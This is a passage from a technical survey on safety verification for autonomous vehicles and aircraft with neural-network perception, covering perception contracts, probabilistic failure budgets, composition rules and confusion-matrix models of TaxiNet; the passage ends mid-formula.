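Verification generally scales only to networks of modest size, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) says that loose bounds have extended verification to larger networks, but that vision-based controllers remain difficult, partly because safety is hard to define in terms of images. The proofs by Akinwande and colleagues, described in the first section, used images of 32 by 32 pixels and took hundreds of hours.

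Many of these proofs also cover the wrong region of inputs. They often show that the output barely changes when each pixel of a stored photograph changes slightly. But when a car's nose dips, the edge of a white van moves across the picture and some pixels switch from white to black, which puts the new picture outside that region. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes the uncertainty as geometric changes to the image, and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach under them. This brings the region closer to what happens on a road, but someone still has to justify that the listed transformations cover the real ones.

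### Deriving the error that a controller can tolerate

Perception contracts are based on the controller instead of the network. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines one as a set of pairs, each with a true value and an estimate. A pair belongs in the set only if a controller that acts on the estimate keeps the system inside an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves when its perception is perfect.

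Under its perception contract, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must start braking by the time it is 27 metres away, since it could not otherwise stop with more than 2 metres left. It must not brake when it is more than 30 metres away.

| True distance | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|
| more than 30 m | more than 29 m |
| more than 28 m, up to 30 m | any |
| more than 27 m, up to 28 m | 29 m or less |

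At 100 metres the network can underestimate the distance by 70 metres without consequence, but at 27.5 metres it may overestimate by at most 1.5 metres. These requirements are much weaker than a 1-metre error bound on every frame.

In Astorga and colleagues' approach, engineers can prove that the system is safe if the network meets the contract. But without a formal model of the images, they can only test whether the network meets it.

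Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a simulated electric vehicle in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. A network called LaneNet estimated the vehicle's heading and its distance from the lane centre, and a standard controller steered. They divided the states with positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15° off into as many as 160 cells.

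1. They collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true values. This captures systematic bias.
2. An optimisation program found the smallest distance between that prediction and any estimate that would make the controller break the invariant.
3. They set the radius of the permitted estimates just below that distance, so that every estimate within the radius is safe.

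A program-analysis tool then checked the steering code with these sets in place of the network. The researchers also measured precision, the share of test images for which the network's estimate fell inside the permitted set. With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision was higher on images of two-lane roads alone than on a mix of two-, four- and six-lane roads.

The proof requires every estimate to be in the permitted set, so even 90% precision falls well short. At 20 frames a second, the network would leave that set about twice a second. The vehicle may still stay in its lane, because one poor steering command moves it only slightly, but the proof no longer applies.

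Precision was lowest near the lane centre. The invariant required that the tracking error never increase between steps, and a perfectly centred vehicle can meet this only with a perfect estimate. A well-steered vehicle spends most of its time near the centre, so the proof is missing for the most common state, although Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap unimportant because a centred vehicle is safe. Astorga and colleagues describe a lane-keeping invariant that allows the most error in the middle of the lane and the least at its edge. The tolerable error therefore depends on the invariant as well as the vehicle, and engineers should try a different invariant before concluding that the network is at fault.

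The later version of the study, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, gives a statistical bound on the precision. In parts of the state space, the precision exceeds 90% with probability at least 0.9. The method needs only a few seconds of computing per cell, although LaneNet processes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. The largest images the researchers knew of in earlier studies of this kind were 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. The method can handle large networks because it does not analyse their internal structure.

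Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract in reverse while the car is driving. A second network predicts a set of possible true states from the perception network's estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous state in the set. They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state.

They tested this in simulation on a car that follows another car and keeps its lane. One network detected the vehicle ahead, a depth camera helped to measure its distance, and LaneNet found the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

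| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 |
| Networks alone | 9 |
| Networks with correction | 42 |

Only the 9 scenarios with clear skies were safe without correction. The correction added 2.8% to the completion time on average. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the researchers found moments when the predicted set did not contain the true state. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

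All three controllers used the same networks and the same correction, but one steering method accounted for nine of the 12 remaining failures and another had none. The car's safety therefore depends on both the containment rate and how much harm the controller does when it acts on a wrong state.

### The braking car's margin both ways

The car brakes at an estimated distance of 28 metres plus a margin for overestimates. Suppose the estimation error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. For a permitted risk of 1 in 1,000 per approach, the quantile is 3.09 and the margin is 3.09 × 0.3, or about 0.93 metres. For 1 in a billion, the quantile is 6.00 and the margin is 1.80 metres. If the designers know only that the error never exceeds 2 metres, the margin is 2 metres.

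The table shows how often the gap could fall to 2 metres or less with each margin if the errors follow the assumed distribution, if rain doubles their standard deviation, or if a bent camera mount makes every estimate exactly 2 metres too long.

| Margin | Standard deviation 0.3 m | Standard deviation 0.6 m | Every estimate 2 m too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 m | 1 approach in 1,000 | 1 in 16 | every approach |
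| 1.80 m | 1 in a billion | 1 in 740 | 1 in 5 |
| 2.00 m | 1 in 76 billion | 1 in 2,300 | never |

The 0.93-metre margin protects against ordinary scatter, but in a fleet of a million cars with ten approaches each per year, it could still permit 10,000 violations a year. The 1.80-metre margin would reduce that to one per century, but only if the normal distribution is accurate six standard deviations from its mean, an assumption discussed in a later section on wrong models. The 2-metre margin protects against every error up to 2 metres, however often such errors occur and however the errors in successive frames are related.

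The first two columns use a normal distribution, which has no largest error, so they conflict with the worst-case assumption behind the 2-metre margin. Under that distribution, the assumption is false about once in 76 billion approaches, or once in 2,300 in the rain. The contract guarantees nothing in those approaches, though the car may still do reasonably well. For example, the braking formula shows that an error of 2.5 metres leaves a gap of more than 1.5 metres.

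In this example the worst-case margin is only 20 centimetres longer than the one-in-a-billion margin, so designers who can justify the 2-metre bound have little reason to use a threshold. The worst-case margin would add far more distance for the camera from an earlier section, whose estimate is 15 metres too long in 1 frame out of 1,000. The car would have to brake at 43 metres, and it would normally stop 17 to 18 metres behind the other vehicle.

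### Assumptions that fail and distributions that change

Li and colleagues argue that designs that meet a specification over the whole range of uncertain behaviour tend to be overly conservative. The 15-metre camera supports this, but the 2-metre camera shows that the added conservatism can also be small. The amount depends on how far the largest possible error exceeds the usual errors, which designers can estimate before they choose.

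Watson and colleagues also object that a contract cannot quantify the system's safety when a component doesn't meet it. In the lane-keeping study, the network left the permitted set in at least some frames of nearly every kind, and engineers cannot calculate the consequences from the proof. They need a probabilistic model of the errors, and a later section describes how to build one.

A threshold has the opposite weakness, because whether a component meets it depends on the mix of situations, as the low-sun example showed. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that an experimental system uses to guide aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of images taken in bright light but only 53.87% of those taken in the dark. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 88% if nine images in ten are bright and about 73% if half are. Hsieh and colleagues warned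 that their precision figures also depend on the mix. They drew test images uniformly from all the simulated conditions, so their percentages are not probabilities of safe driving on any real road.

The usefulness of a worst-case contract can also depend on the mix of roads and weather, because the contract may assume particular operating conditions. The contract "in dry weather and ordinary light, the error never exceeds 1 metre" contains no probability, but it offers little assurance for a car that often drives in rain. A buyer comparing it with a probability threshold therefore has to ask how often the assumption holds.

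A worst-case contract holds however often each situation occurs, as long as the situations satisfy its assumption. If the contract covers both an empty motorway and a crowded street, the manufacturer can sell the car in a new country without new traffic statistics. Testers can also search directly for the worst case, whereas under a probability threshold they must sample situations in the proportions that the requirement specifies.

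A probability threshold suits a component that has no useful worst-case bound. It lets a manufacturer sell a car whose camera is very good but occasionally wrong, and it gives regulators a number to compare with human drivers' performance. Formal methods can't settle whether those occasional failures are acceptable, because that is a judgement about risk.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Suppose the car estimates distance from the height of the characters on the number plate ahead, as Reddy and Liu propose, and the vehicle ahead has a plate with characters 20% smaller than the standard. They look as small as standard characters 25% farther away, so the car estimates 35 metres when the true distance is 28. It starts to brake when the true distance is about 23 metres and hits the other vehicle at roughly 20 km/h. This happens on every approach to that vehicle.

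Such a plate may appear in one approach out of ten million in ordinary traffic, so it barely affects the failure probability over natural inputs. A threshold limits the probability that a natural input makes the car fail. But an attacker who knows one input that causes failure can present it every time, so the failure probability under attack is 1.

An engineer could try to include attacks in the distribution. If a share s of approaches involves a successful attack and the car otherwise fails with probability p, the total failure probability is (1 − s) × p + s. For the car that meets low sun in 0.5% of approaches, p is about 6 in 100,000, so it stays within a threshold of 1 in 10,000 only if successful attacks occur in at most about 1 approach out of 25,000. But the engineer cannot establish s from past data, because people who learn that an attack works may use it more often.

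A worst-case contract protects against an attacker if its assumption covers everything the attacker can do. A proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the output rules out only attacks that make such changes. It does not cover the small plate, which changes the image by more than that and also violates any assumption that plates are standard. Designers therefore have to specify what an attacker can change, such as plates and stickers but not the camera's software, and prove the guarantee for all of those changes. If they cannot, a second sensor that the same trick doesn't affect gives better protection than a stricter probability threshold.

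Perception contracts help define a successful attack. For the braking car, an attacker has to make the estimate exceed 29 metres when the true distance is between 27 and 28 metres. A large error at 100 metres does not help the attacker unless it triggers needless braking. Astorga and colleagues suggest that testers use a contract this way, by generating images on which the network violates it.

### Strict inside rated conditions, a probability outside

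Engineers don't have to use one form for the whole car. They can require a strict guarantee under rated conditions, such as ordinary light and a clean lens, and bound the probability of everything else. If the car cannot fail while the conditions hold, then

P(failure) = P(conditions fail) × P(failure, given that they fail).

Suppose engineers have justified the 1-metre bound for every approach except those in low sun, which make up 0.5% of the total. If they know nothing about how the car performs in low sun, they must assume that it fails in all of those approaches, and 0.5% is 50 times the permitted 1 in 10,000. They could meet the overall requirement by showing through testing that the car fails in at most 2% of low-sun approaches, since 0.005 × 0.02 is 0.0001, but this would not make those approaches any safer.

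Slowing down in low sun would protect the driver better. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car needs about 14 metres to stop. With the 29-metre trigger unchanged, it can tolerate a distance error of about 12 metres instead of 1. The strict contract could then also cover low sun, as long as the car recognises low sun early enough to slow down and its error stays within 12 metres. The probability in the requirement would apply to failures to recognise low sun, which may be easier to measure than distance errors.

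Finding the rated conditions is a research problem. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) look for the range of environmental conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable. Their contracts use a Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from the desired state and must keep falling. They tested the method on automated landing, using rendered images and Google Earth images.

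The probability can also apply to the estimate. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a set that contains the true value with high probability, and designed a controller that uses the set to land a quadcopter. The quadcopter landed safely in their experiments, whereas a baseline that ignored the set failed. The protection level in satellite navigation has the same structure, as does the work by Miao and colleagues, where the 91.2% is an example of how much can remain unproven when the theorem about the controller is complete.

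Another option is to write probabilities into the contract, as Li and colleagues do with chance constraints. The car's controller could assume that the estimate in the decisive frame is at most 1 metre too long with probability 0.9999, and guarantee a gap above 2 metres with the same probability. Other researchers leave probabilities out of the assumption and guarantee, but require the component to satisfy the contract with a stated probability. The two forms can differ when the assumption is uncertain, so a specification should state which one it uses. The next section covers the arithmetic for combining several such contracts.

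All of these combinations rely on a measured frequency, which can change after the car goes on sale. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore treats checking against deployment data as part of the problem, along with building a model of the perception system from samples and calculating a safety guarantee from that model.

| Situation | Form that fits better | Reason |
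|---|---|---|
| The part follows written rules and has a few numerical inputs, like the braking controller | worst-case contract | engineers can prove it without traffic statistics |
| The input is a camera image from an open road | probability threshold | nobody can describe all possible images, but testers can sample them |
| The largest possible error is close to the usual errors | worst-case contract | the extra margin is small |
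| The largest possible error is many times the usual ones | probability threshold | the worst-case margin would make the car impractical |
| Nobody can defend a mix of situations | worst-case contract or a required design feature | a probability without a distribution has no meaning |
| Somebody may tamper with the input | worst-case contract over everything an attacker can change, or a different second sensor | natural frequencies do not limit an attacker |
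| A few users meet the bad conditions far more often than others | worst-case contract, or a separate threshold for each condition | an average can hide their risk |
| The system can recognise the conditions in which its component is unreliable | strict contract in the good conditions, threshold for the rest | the car can slow down or hand over when the conditions fail |

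## Dividing the permitted failure probability among components

The braking car may fail in 1 approach out of 10,000. That allowance covers bad distance estimates, weak brakes and everything else that can bring the gap down to 2 metres. Several suppliers usually make these parts, so the car maker has to give each a share. It might allow the camera network 7 failures in 100,000 approaches and the brakes 3. The controller needs no share, because engineers can prove that it meets its contract. To check whether such shares are small enough, the car maker needs probabilistic contracts and a rule for combining them.

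### Probabilities inside a contract or around it

The StSTL contracts of Li and colleagues include probabilities in both the assumption and the guarantee. For example, the car's controller would assume that the estimate is good enough with probability at least 0.9999 and guarantee a gap above 2 metres with the same probability. Other researchers leave probabilities out of the contract and require a random run to satisfy it with a stated probability. Delahaye and Caillaud developed an early version of this approach in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008).

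Suppose the camera is worse than expected, and its estimate is good enough in only 999 approaches out of 1,000. The StSTL contract's assumption is then false, so the contract guarantees nothing about any approach. The contract without probabilities still covers each of the 999 approaches with a good estimate. It also suits learned components better, because testers can check one run at a time and count the results. An StSTL contract has the advantage that software can check it against a mathematical model before anyone has built the system.

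Probabilities can also be part of a component's model. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2012) assigns them to the component's transitions between states, for example to represent its reliability.

### How a solver checks an StSTL contract

Checking that a contract is compatible or consistent requires finding states and control inputs that make its assumption or its guarantee true, respectively. Li and colleagues turn this search into a mixed-integer program, a list of inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be 0 or 1.

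1. They replace each chance constraint with an inequality S ≤ 0 on the mean and the standard deviation, as in the Gaussian case described earlier.
2. They give each part of the formula a variable b that is 0 or 1, and write S ≤ (1 − b) × M, where M is a very large number. If b is 1, the original inequality must hold. If b is 0, the inequality has no effect.
3. They link the variables. The variable for "always" can be 1 only if the variables for all the time steps are 1, while "eventually" needs only one of them.
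4. They require the variable for the whole formula to be 1 and let a solver search for a solution.

The solver checks refinement by searching for a behaviour that violates one of the two inclusions that define it. If none exists, the refinement holds.

Li and colleagues use the sum of absolute values described earlier as an upper bound on the square root in step 1, and add a linear lower bound. Suppose two independent sources of error, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 metres, affect the braking car's final gap. Their combined standard deviation is 0.5 metres, so the car needs a mean gap of 2 + 3.72 × 0.5 = 3.86 metres. The upper bound is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 metres, which requires a mean gap of 4.60 metres. The lower bound is this sum divided by the square root of the number of terms, 0.7 / √2 ≈ 0.495 metres, which requires 3.84 metres.

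| Largest mean gap the car can achieve | Strict version (4.60 m) | Loose version (3.84 m) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | has a solution | has a solution | consistent |
| 4.2 m | no solution | has a solution | undecided |
| 3.5 m | no solution | no solution | inconsistent |

The strict version, or under-approximation, can prove only that a solution exists, and the loose version, or over-approximation, only that none exists. A tool with just the strict version would give the same result for 4.2 and 3.5 metres, although the exact requirement is achievable for only one of them. When the loose version has a solution but the strict one doesn't, Li and colleagues replace the straight-line bounds with bounds made of several line segments, and repeat this until the strict version has a solution or the loose version has none.

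In one of their refinement checks, the first contract assumes that a state variable starts between 1 and 2, and guarantees that the probability of its being at most 1 two steps later is below 0.7. The second contract assumes only that the variable starts at or below 3, and guarantees that the probability of its being at most 2 is below 0.6. Any value of at most 1 is also at most 2, so the probability of a value of at most 1 is also below 0.6, and the second contract refines the first. For a system with 100 state variables, the approximate check took about 20 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time the exact check took.

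### The aircraft's power supply

Li and colleagues' main example is the aircraft electrical system whose battery formula appeared earlier. Three generators, two of 100 kilowatts and one of 85, feed two main supply lines. Two further lines sit behind these, each with a battery, ten loads that the controller may switch off and ten that it may not. Each load's power draw is normally distributed.

The system's contract assumes that each battery starts between 20% and 100% full and that at least two generators work. It guarantees, among other things, that a battery at 25% or less will be at least 40% full within five steps with probability at least 0.95, and that the controller will disconnect any failed generator. The researchers' software proved the contract consistent, then used the same inequalities to produce the controller by searching for the solution that switches off the fewest loads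 and changes connections least often.

In the simulations, the second generator stopped after 34 seconds. A backup controller immediately connected the 85-kilowatt generator in its place, but each line needed more than 85 kilowatts on average, so the backup also switched off loads. At 40 seconds the main controller, which plans every 10 seconds, began to alternate the two remaining generators between the lines. A battery could then charge while its line had the large generator and supply the shortfall while it had the small one, so all the loads came back on.

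The contract assumes that at least two generators work, without assigning that condition a probability. If two generators fail on the same flight, the contract guarantees nothing. The aircraft maker has to bound the probability of such failures separately and include it in the total, just as the car maker must for conditions in which the camera's contract does not apply.

The designers also had to choose thresholds such as 0.95 in advance. In *Quantitative Verification and Design Space Exploration under Uncertainty with Parametric Stochastic Contracts*, Oh, Lora and Nuzzo (2022) leave such numbers open as parameters and set them with a two-level optimisation. The upper level chooses the parameters, and the lower level works out how well the system then satisfies its contract. The optimisation searches for regions of parameter values that meet the requirement and picks the best values in them.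 They applied the method to a perception system with several sensors and to an automatic cruise control.

### The rule for adding up failures

Suppose the camera satisfies its contract with probability at least p₁ and the brakes satisfy theirs with probability at least p₂. The combination can go wrong only if at least one of the two contracts fails. By the union bound, this has a probability of at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). The probability that both contracts hold is therefore at least

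1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Vin and colleagues prove this rule for composed contracts. For the car's permitted failure probabilities of 7 and 3 in 100,000, the result is 0.99993 + 0.99997 − 1 = 0.9999, exactly the required threshold. With more than two parts, engineers subtract the sum of the parts' permitted failure probabilities from 1.

Delahaye and Caillaud obtain the product p₁ × p₂ instead. They divide a component's inputs into random ones, with a known distribution, and unrestricted ones, which may take any value. A run counts as a success only if the guarantee holds for every value of the unrestricted inputs. They combine two contracts only if the contracts' random inputs are separate and independent, which justifies the product.

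Assuming independence barely improves the guarantee when failures are rare. For the car's shares, the product exceeds the sum rule's 0.9999 by about 2 in a billion. Even for two parts that each work with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the sum rule gives 0.80. An engineer combining parts that must all work can therefore use the sum rule without having to justify independence.

The rule requires both probabilities to refer to the same exposure and the same mix of situations. A brake failure probability measured on a dry test track cannot be added to a camera failure probability measured over a year of mixed weather. Hourly failure rates must first be converted to probabilities over the same exposure. A computer with 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour has about a 2 in 100 billion chance of failing during a six-second approach, so it needs almost no share of the permitted failure probability,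 provided the car detects faults that occur before the approach.

The rule also doesn't specify how to divide the allowance. Suppose the camera's error and the stopping distance are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 metres. If each part is allowed 5 failures in 100,000, the two margins add up to 1.56 metres. The best division gives the camera about three quarters of the allowance and shortens this total by only 1 to 2 centimetres.

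Testing costs can differ greatly between components. Showing with 95% confidence that a component's failure probability is at most δ takes roughly 3/δ tests without a failure (derived in a later section). If one camera test costs as much as 100 brake tests, the total cost is lowest when the camera's share of the permitted failure probability is √100 = 10 times the brakes' share. Testing then costs 40% less than it would with equal shares. The car maker should therefore give the larger share to the part that is more expensive to test, even if that part is no less reliable.

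Sometimes engineers discover a cause of failure after the suppliers have delivered. In an example from Delahaye and Caillaud, two suppliers build parts assuming that a certain fault never happens, and their contracts hold with probabilities α and β. Then the fault turns out to be possible. The researchers keep the old contracts and multiply αβ by a third factor γ, the probability that the system is safe, given that it is safe or the fault has occurred. If nobody can estimate γ, engineers can subtract the probability of the fault from αβ instead. For example, mud on the lens in 2 out of 100,000 approaches would lower the car's 0.9999 to 0.99988.

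Later work applies these ideas to more general systems. *Probabilistic Contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability as well as reliability and reduces the checks to standard verification problems. Hampus and Nyberg (2024) point out that many safety specifications exist to limit the probability of unwanted events within certain time intervals. Their later theory of contracts includes machine learning and sensor reports of nonexistent objects among the sources of randomness.

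### When the assumption rarely holds

A run satisfies an ordinary contract whenever the assumption is false in that run. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it can make a useless component look reliable. Suppose the contract is "if low sun shines into the lens, the estimate is at most 1 metre too long". If low sun occurs in 1% of approaches and the network's estimate is more than 1 metre too long in all of them, the contract holds in the other 99%, so the network satisfies it with probability 0.99.

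With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee,

P(A → G) = 1 − P(A) × P(G fails, given A).

When A is rare, the last factor can be as high as 1 and hardly affect the total. A requirement that avoids this uses the conditional probability

P(G, given A) ≥ p,

which is 0 for the network in the example. If the specification has to use the first form, its threshold must be much stricter. With low sun in 1% of approaches, a 0.99 chance of success in low sun corresponds to a threshold of 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999. Testers should also count only the runs in which the assumption holds. Of 100,000 random approaches, about 99,000 would provide no information about low sun.

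Vacuous successes do no harm when another component's contract covers the assumption. The controller's contract holds vacuously whenever the estimate is too long, but the camera's contract limits how often that happens. The sum rule includes the probability of such an estimate. The problem remains for assumptions that no component guarantees, such as "the vehicle ahead is stationary". For these, the car maker has to state how often the assumption holds or use the conditional form.

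Let A be the event that the estimate is good and G the event that the brakes suffice. Then P(A and G) = P(A) × P(G, given A), whether or not the two events are independent. If the estimate is good with probability 0.99993, and the brakes suffice in a fraction 0.99997 of the approaches with a good estimate, then both work with probability 0.9999. The brakes' figure must come from approaches in which the estimate was good.

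### ScenicProver's emergency-braking car

The tool ScenicProver, by Vin and colleagues, carries out this kind of accounting. It accepts three kinds of evidence:

- Tests: the tool simulates randomly drawn runs, counts those that satisfy the contract, and calculates a lower bound by the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact procedure for pass-or-fail counts that a later section explains.
- Proofs: the user writes a proof in Lean 4, a language whose checker verifies every step. A proved contract gets probability 1.
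- Assumptions: the user enters a probability and a confidence level, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

For the emergency-braking car, Vin and colleagues assume that the radar and the laser are accurate to 0.1 metres under their manufacturers' rated conditions, meaning that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and there is no rain or snow. They prove that the median of the three sensors' readings is then also accurate to 0.1 metres. These conditions cover 35% of the simulated situations.

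They cover the other 65% by testing. The sum rule would overstate the failure probability here, because the two contracts concern the same component in different conditions. They instead combine the contracts with a new operation, the weak merge, which averages the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how often each set of conditions occurs. The tool draws a scene and checks the weather and the width of the car ahead. If the scene meets the rated conditions, the tool counts a success without simulating it and uses the computing time for other scenes.

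Vin and colleagues compared this with testing the perception system in all conditions. Both analyses used eight hours of simulation.

| | All conditions tested | Rated conditions proved, the rest tested |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs with an inaccurate distance | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the car at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

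The last row is 1 percentage point lower than the one above it because of the brakes. Vin and colleagues did not test them, but assumed that full braking slows the car as specified with probability 99%, at 99.9% confidence. The sum rule then gives 95.59% + 99% − 1 = 94.59%. Even if perception never failed, the result for the car could not exceed 99%. At the observed success rate, more simulation could raise the bound only to about 95.4%. In the illustrative car, a 1% failure probability for the brakes would be a hundred times the whole allowance.

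The counts in the table are hard to reconcile. Outside the rated conditions, the system failed in 197 of 3,643 simulated runs, or 5.4%. If it never fails inside them, a test of all conditions should find about 128 failures in 3,594 runs, but the test found 220, which is too many to attribute to chance. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes break its assumed guarantee in the rated conditions. If so, the higher figure of 94.59% partly reflects failed runs that the tool counted as successes without simulating them.

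Both figures come from counting the runs in which the distance estimate was ever more than 0.1 metres off, not how often the car got too close. Many of these estimation errors may not affect the gap, so testing the gap directly might give a better bound than either figure.

The car's contract also has assumptions, for example that the car starts from a standstill and that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (19 km/h). A drive that breaks any assumption satisfies the contract vacuously, so 94.59% is not a success rate for driving in general.

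### The drone, and the premise of independent evidence

Vin and colleagues' other case study is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and approach them when it is too far away. It estimates its position from satellite navigation and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The researchers assume that the satellite readings are accurate in good reception, that the camera system is accurate in winds up to 6 metres per second, and that the drone follows its commands closely in light wind. They prove the rest in Lean. All rated conditions hold in 53% of the scenes.

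In eight hours, an ordinary test of the whole drone completed 1,752 flights without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the success probability at 99.9% confidence. The combined analysis counted 3,718 successes, which raised the lower bound to 99.81%. It simulated 1,738 of those flights and counted the rest as successes because their scenes met the rated conditions.

Unlike the contract for the car's brakes, the drone's three contracts are assumed to hold with probability 1. If each held in 99.9% of flights, the sum rule would subtract 0.3 percentage points and leave a bound of 99.51%, which is lower than the ordinary test achieves without these assumptions. The gain from the combined analysis therefore depends on the component guarantees being much more reliable than the bound itself.

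Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, while the researchers needed significant time to write the car's proofs by hand. The Lean checker rejects incorrect proofs from either source, but it cannot detect a false assumption about a sensor.

Vin and colleagues combine results by multiplying their confidence levels. For the car, this gives 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. They assume that all evidence is independent, so that an error in one bound does not make an error in another more likely. The assumption makes almost no difference here. Each bound is wrong with probability at most 0.001, so by the union bound the probability that either is wrong is at most 0.002. The confidence is therefore at least 0.998 even if the errors are related.

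Errors that affect all the evidence at once are a bigger problem. Every test ran in a simulator, and Vin and colleagues note that their results hold only for the simulated system. If the simulator draws rain badly, all the bounds for rainy conditions may be wrong, and a higher confidence level does not correct this. The 99.9% confidence in the brakes is also only a number the user enters until somebody runs the tests. The project poster *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (2024) describes how Nuzzo's research group represents safety arguments as networks of contracts and uses Bayesian networks to quantify confidence in them. A Bayesian network can represent a doubt that several pieces of evidence share.

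### Redundancy and common causes

Designers often add a second sensor so that the car stays safe when the first one fails. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail in 1 approach out of 10,000, and the car is safe if either works. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 1 approach out of 100 million. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the probability that both fail can be as high as 1 in 10,000, the same as for one sensor. Assuming independence therefore changes the result by a factor of 10,000 here, though it hardly matters when all the parts have to work.

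Without assuming independence, the bound on the failure probability is worse for a median of three sensors than for one sensor. The median can be badly wrong only if at least two sensors fail. If each fails with probability δ, the average number of failures per approach is 3δ. Every approach with a badly wrong median has at least two failures, so the probability of such a median is at most 3δ/2. For δ = 0.001 this bound is 0.0015, whereas it would be about 0.000003 if the failures were independent.

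A common cause is a condition that makes several parts fail together. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of approaches, and each of two sensors fails in 1 approach out of 100 in fog and 1 in 100,000 otherwise. Each sensor then fails in about 11 approaches out of 100,000, and multiplying the two overall rates gives 1.2 in 100 million. But the probability that fog occurs and both sensors fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, about 80 times as high. Engineers who know the common cause can multiply the rates within each condition and then average over the conditions, but they still have to argue that nothing else connects the failures.

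The wind in the drone study is also a common cause, since it degrades both the position estimates and the drone's response to commands. The sum rule still holds because a flight needs both parts to work. If they fail on the same flights, fewer flights go wrong than the rule allows for.

Learned components can fail together for reasons less obvious than fog. Two copies of one network make the same mistake on the same image. Two different networks trained on the same images may both miss a white lorry against a bright sky because the training set contained few examples. Radar failures are more likely to be independent of camera failures because radar measures distance in a different way, although heavy rain can affect both.

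Demonstrating a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million directly would take hundreds of millions of approaches. Testers can instead collect approaches in which the camera failed and count how often the radar failed too. If the radar worked in all of 300 such approaches, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at most 1% of the time when the camera fails. With a camera failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the joint rate is then at most 1 in a million. The 300 approaches must be typical of the camera's failures on the road, so testers could not collect them all in one foggy week.

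Arnholm Söderberg's master's thesis (2024) derives probabilistic specifications for the parts of a redundant braking system for an autonomous vehicle at Scania. It starts from a scenario in EU regulation in which the vehicle must brake in time to avoid a collision. Two braking circuits can fail independently if they have separate power and hydraulics. But if both depend on the same camera network for the command to brake, neither will brake when the network misses a vehicle.

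## Computing system failure from the measured errors of a learned component

The sum rule counts every run in which a component breaks its contract as a failure, even if no harm follows. This is reasonable for a car that has one chance to brake, but a taxiing aircraft gets a new camera image at every step and can steer back after a mistake. Its chance of leaving the taxiway therefore depends on which mistakes the network makes, where the aircraft is at the time and what the controller does next. Engineers can calculate that chance from the network's test results and a model of the rest of the system.

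Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* presents such a calculation for the experimental system that uses Boeing's TaxiNet. She and her colleagues published the calculation in 2023. TaxiNet takes a 360 by 200 pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. The system fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35° away from it. On 11,108 test images from Boeing, the estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9°.

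### From test images to probabilities

The team replaced the camera and the network with a table. They divided the distance into five cells 3.2 metres wide and the heading into three cells of about 23°, which makes 15 states. For each test image, they knew the true cell and the cell that contained the network's estimate. A confusion matrix records how often each pair occurs. Dividing a count by its row total gives the probability of that estimate in that true state.

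| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (within about 11.7° of the line) | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left (11.7° to 35°) | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network places it in the wrong heading cell almost a third of the time, and in nearly all of these errors it classifies the aircraft as turned left. The size of the table depends only on the number of cells, so the method works for a network of any size and needs no model of the camera.

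The 2023 study used one matrix for distance and another for heading, which treats the two errors as unrelated. Watson and colleagues (2025) studied the same network but counted all 15 combined states in a single matrix, which can record cases where both estimates are wrong at once.

### Closing the loop

The controller and the aircraft's movement follow simple rules. For each true state, a program goes through the possible estimates, finds the command that the controller gives for each one, and finds the state to which that command takes the aircraft. It then adds up the probabilities of all the estimates that lead to the same next state:

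P(next state is s′, given state s) = sum of α(s, y) over all estimates y that lead from s to s′,

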